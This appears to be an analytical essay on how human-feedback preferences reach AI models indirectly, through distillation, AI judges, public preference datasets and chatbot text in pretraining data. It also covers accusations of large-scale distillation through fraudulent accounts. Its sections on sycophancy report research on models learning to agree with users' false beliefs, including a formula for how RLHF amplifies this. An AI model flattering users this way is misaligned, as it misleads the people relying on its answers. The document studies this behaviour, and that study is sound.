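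A student inherits only what its developer asks about. If the gardening company never asks about self-harm, its training data won't include the careful replies on that subject that annotators may have rewarded. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar point in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student could therefore learn the writing style that annotators preferred without learning their judgments about safety.

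### The dispute over distillation

Developers train models on the answers of each other's models on a large scale, a practice called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

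In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of improper distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through resellers that hide their customers' identities. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and claim that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

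The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of models it supposedly copied includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation common practice and noted that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Chinese officials had already defended it at a July meeting as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people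 familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of the six companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, depending on the length of each exchange. That is 7.5 to 20 times the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, and could meaningfully improve a model. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share is negligible and doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies. Reinforcement learning requires a model to train on its own answers, and copying another model's answers can't replace that. However,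 Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, not any use of other companies' models.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much skill the Chinese companies gained and whether they broke any rules. Those questions matter less for human feedback, because if MiniMax trained on Claude's answers, its model could have picked up some of the preferences of Anthropic's crowd workers whether or not it became much more capable. The effect would probably be smaller for code, where passing a test matters more than style, and most of what Anthropic saw MiniMax collect involved coding and using software tools. The American agencies' list for DeepSeek also includes creative writing and coaching, where human taste matters more.

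### Earlier models as teachers

Developers also distil their own models. Anthropic says leading companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation can also help train the next generation of models. OpenAI's summary under EU law lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so if annotators' choices shaped GPT-5.6, the synthetic data is one way they could have influenced Astra.

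That would still be direct use if OpenAI collected the choices. But the company also used third-party models to generate data for purposes such as instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, and it inherits any human feedback used to train those models. OpenAI doesn't name the models or say how much data they produced, so it may be inheriting feedback from competitors as well as paying for its own human data.

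### Judges that learned from people

A model can also pass on preferences by scoring answers it didn't write. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had given Claude rubric-based grading tasks, which made Claude work as a reward model. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers, so the workers' choices may have influenced Claude's grades. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics and is unlikely to have used Claude as a live judge during reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts.

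Public datasets make this kind of inheritance available to anyone. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 63,967 prompts, each with answers from four models. Instead of human annotators, GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, scored each of the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing just over a million judgments.

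To see how well the scores matched human preferences, the team trained a reward model on them and tested it on four datasets of human choices. It predicted the human choice 66.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding public human preference data to the training raised the average to 71 percent. But the gain was only 0.1 percentage points on the one test set with no counterpart in the training data, so the human data may mostly have taught the reward model the habits of particular groups of raters.

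GPT-4's scores contain information about what people like, but they don't show where GPT-4 learned it. It could have come from OpenAI's annotators or from the reviews, arguments and corrections in GPT-4's pretraining text. The same uncertainty applies to experiments in which AI judges match human ones, because the AI judges' success may be partly due to feedback from earlier annotators.

UltraFeedback spread quickly. Developers trained the chat model Zephyr-7B-β on a version that pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, picked at random. Researchers were still using that version in 2026, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compare it with four other popular public datasets:

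| Dataset | Size | How the better answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 scored the answers |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | More than 1,000 human annotators scored the answers |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixed; it combines more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Mixed; its makers kept preferred answers with high enough scores |
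| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | The worse version has bugs inserted on purpose |

Only HelpSteer2 uses human scores alone. TuluDPO is the largest, but it includes too little information about each pair for a buyer of the finished model, or even the model's developer, to tell easily which choices people made.

The tools for checking these datasets also draw on a mix of human and AI preferences. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model whose training data included Anthropic's human preference labels, votes from an online forum and UltraFeedback. Its scores matched the recorded choice in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs in the four general datasets. A developer that cleaned its data with this reward model would be adding further human and AI preferences, even if it considered the step quality control.

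### Chatbot text in pretraining data

The third route needs no decision by the developer. People publish chatbots' answers on websites, crawlers collect the pages, and a new model learns to predict them. This happened with DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so it almost certainly collected a lot of chatbot text, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

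The evidence for this route is the weakest of the three. It is easy to show that a crawl contains chatbot answers, but hard to show that those answers changed how the finished model behaves, because post-training comes later and has a stronger effect on style. Developers can also filter out machine-written pages, as DeepSeek did for V4, though every filter misses some.

### Favourite words

If human feedback left recognizable marks on a model, outsiders could look for them without relying on developers' disclosures. One possible mark is the overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tests whether annotators' preferences could cause this overuse.

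They first looked for words that became more common after post-training. They took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widespread, and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue the first half of each. One was the base model and the other, Instruct, had been through post-training that included human preferences. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

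Juzek and Ward next tested whether people like these words. They had Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90 percent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Many failed attention checks or answered too quickly, which left 4,039 usable ratings out of 8,000. Raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time.

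The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but they tested its estimate of 52.4 percent against zero instead of 50 percent. Their reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

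Raters also showed the opposite of the expected preference for "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise. When the version with more suspect words contained it, they chose that version only 46.6 percent of the time. Raters may have learned to associate the word with AI, but Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison and would need more data to confirm it. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that they studied only one family of models, and that Instruct differs from the base model in more than human feedback. The evidence for a large change in vocabulary is convincing, but the annotators' part in it is still uncertain.

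### Flattery

Better evidence links human preferences to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in Anthropic's public preference data that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that users' clicks can have a similar effect.

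Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight bias can grow. In a simple case, all answers that agree with a false belief get one score and all answers that correct it get another. Under the penalized objective that developers use in RLHF, the share of agreeing answers then changes as follows:

new share = s × k / (s × k + 1 − s), where k = e^(score gap / β)

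Here s is the share of agreeing answers before training, and β is the drift penalty. Suppose a model agrees with users' false claims 30 percent of the time, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that small bias gives a score gap of 0.2. If β is 0.1, k is about 7.4 and the model ends up agreeing 76 percent of the time. If the annotators had been neutral, k would be 1 and the share would stay at 30 percent.

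Shapira and colleagues report that answers agreeing with the user often got higher scores in their experiments, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. A developer that applied it could train a model on biased human feedback without making it more flattering.

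### Why these marks don't reveal their source

Distillation copies the habits that a teacher model learned from human feedback. If the gardening company's teacher overuses "nuanced" and flatters its users, the 40,000 answers will do the same, and so will the student. A tester who compared the two products would find the same habits in both, although only one developer paid annotators. Training with an AI judge that favors the same kinds of answers could also produce these habits.

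Pretraining on chatbot text could also pass on a weaker form of another model's habits. Suppose 5 percent of a corpus is chatbot text that uses "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the rest uses it 0.6 times. The average is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 51.4, or about 3.1 per million. A model that learned to match this corpus would use the word about five times as often as one trained only on the human text, even before it received any feedback.

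The absence of overused words or flattery doesn't show that a developer hired no annotators, either. Juzek and Ward designed their word list partly so that developers could find and correct such habits, and developers can instruct annotators to penalize flattery. Word counts and sycophancy tests help describe how a model behaves, but they can't establish whether its developer hired anyone.

When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies, it traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests, rather than relying on such marks. In DeepSeek's case, it linked the accounts to specific researchers. Only the company that runs the teacher model has records like these, and they show that someone collected the answers but not which finished product was trained on them.

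### Whether inherited use should count

If every form of inherited use counts, the claim that commercial models use human feedback is nearly impossible to refute, and it doesn't show how a particular company trains its models. A counterexample would be a model trained without a teacher or judge that had learned from people, and without any chatbot answers in its pretraining text. Few current products could meet the last condition, because they need to know about events since 2022, and text from those years includes chatbot answers. Even R1-Zero, which learned to reason from automatic checks alone, fails it. One copied answer among a billion pages would be enough to count as inherited use, because the definition sets no minimum.

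Leaving out inherited use creates a different problem, because it understates how many products depend on annotators. If nine companies distil a tenth company's assistant, only the tenth appears to depend on annotators, yet different choices by those annotators could have changed all ten products. The nine might advertise models made without human labour, and an observer might conclude that the industry hardly needs annotators. But the nine also depend on the tenth to keep improving. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that distils another's models can benefit from newer human feedback this way without paying for it.

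Distillation doesn't create new work for annotators, so estimates of how many people developers hire shouldn't include feedback inherited from other models. Inherited feedback matters more for questions about whose preferences the models reflect and who should be held responsible for the conditions under which people gave that feedback.

A reasonable compromise is to report inherited use separately from direct use, and to count it only when there is evidence of a specific teacher or judge model that had been trained on human feedback. The gardening assistant would count because its developer knows where the 40,000 answers came from, but a model whose training data only included some chatbot text from the web would not. A developer could then refute a claim of inherited use with records showing that it used no such teacher or judge.

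It is difficult to get developers to name the models whose outputs they trained on. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Lambert notes that academics and makers of open models in the United States worried about such terms until the concern faded in 2024, and that no smaller developer had faced action over them. Even so, a company that names the model it learned from might be admitting to a breach of contract, a risk it avoids by stating only that it hired no annotators.
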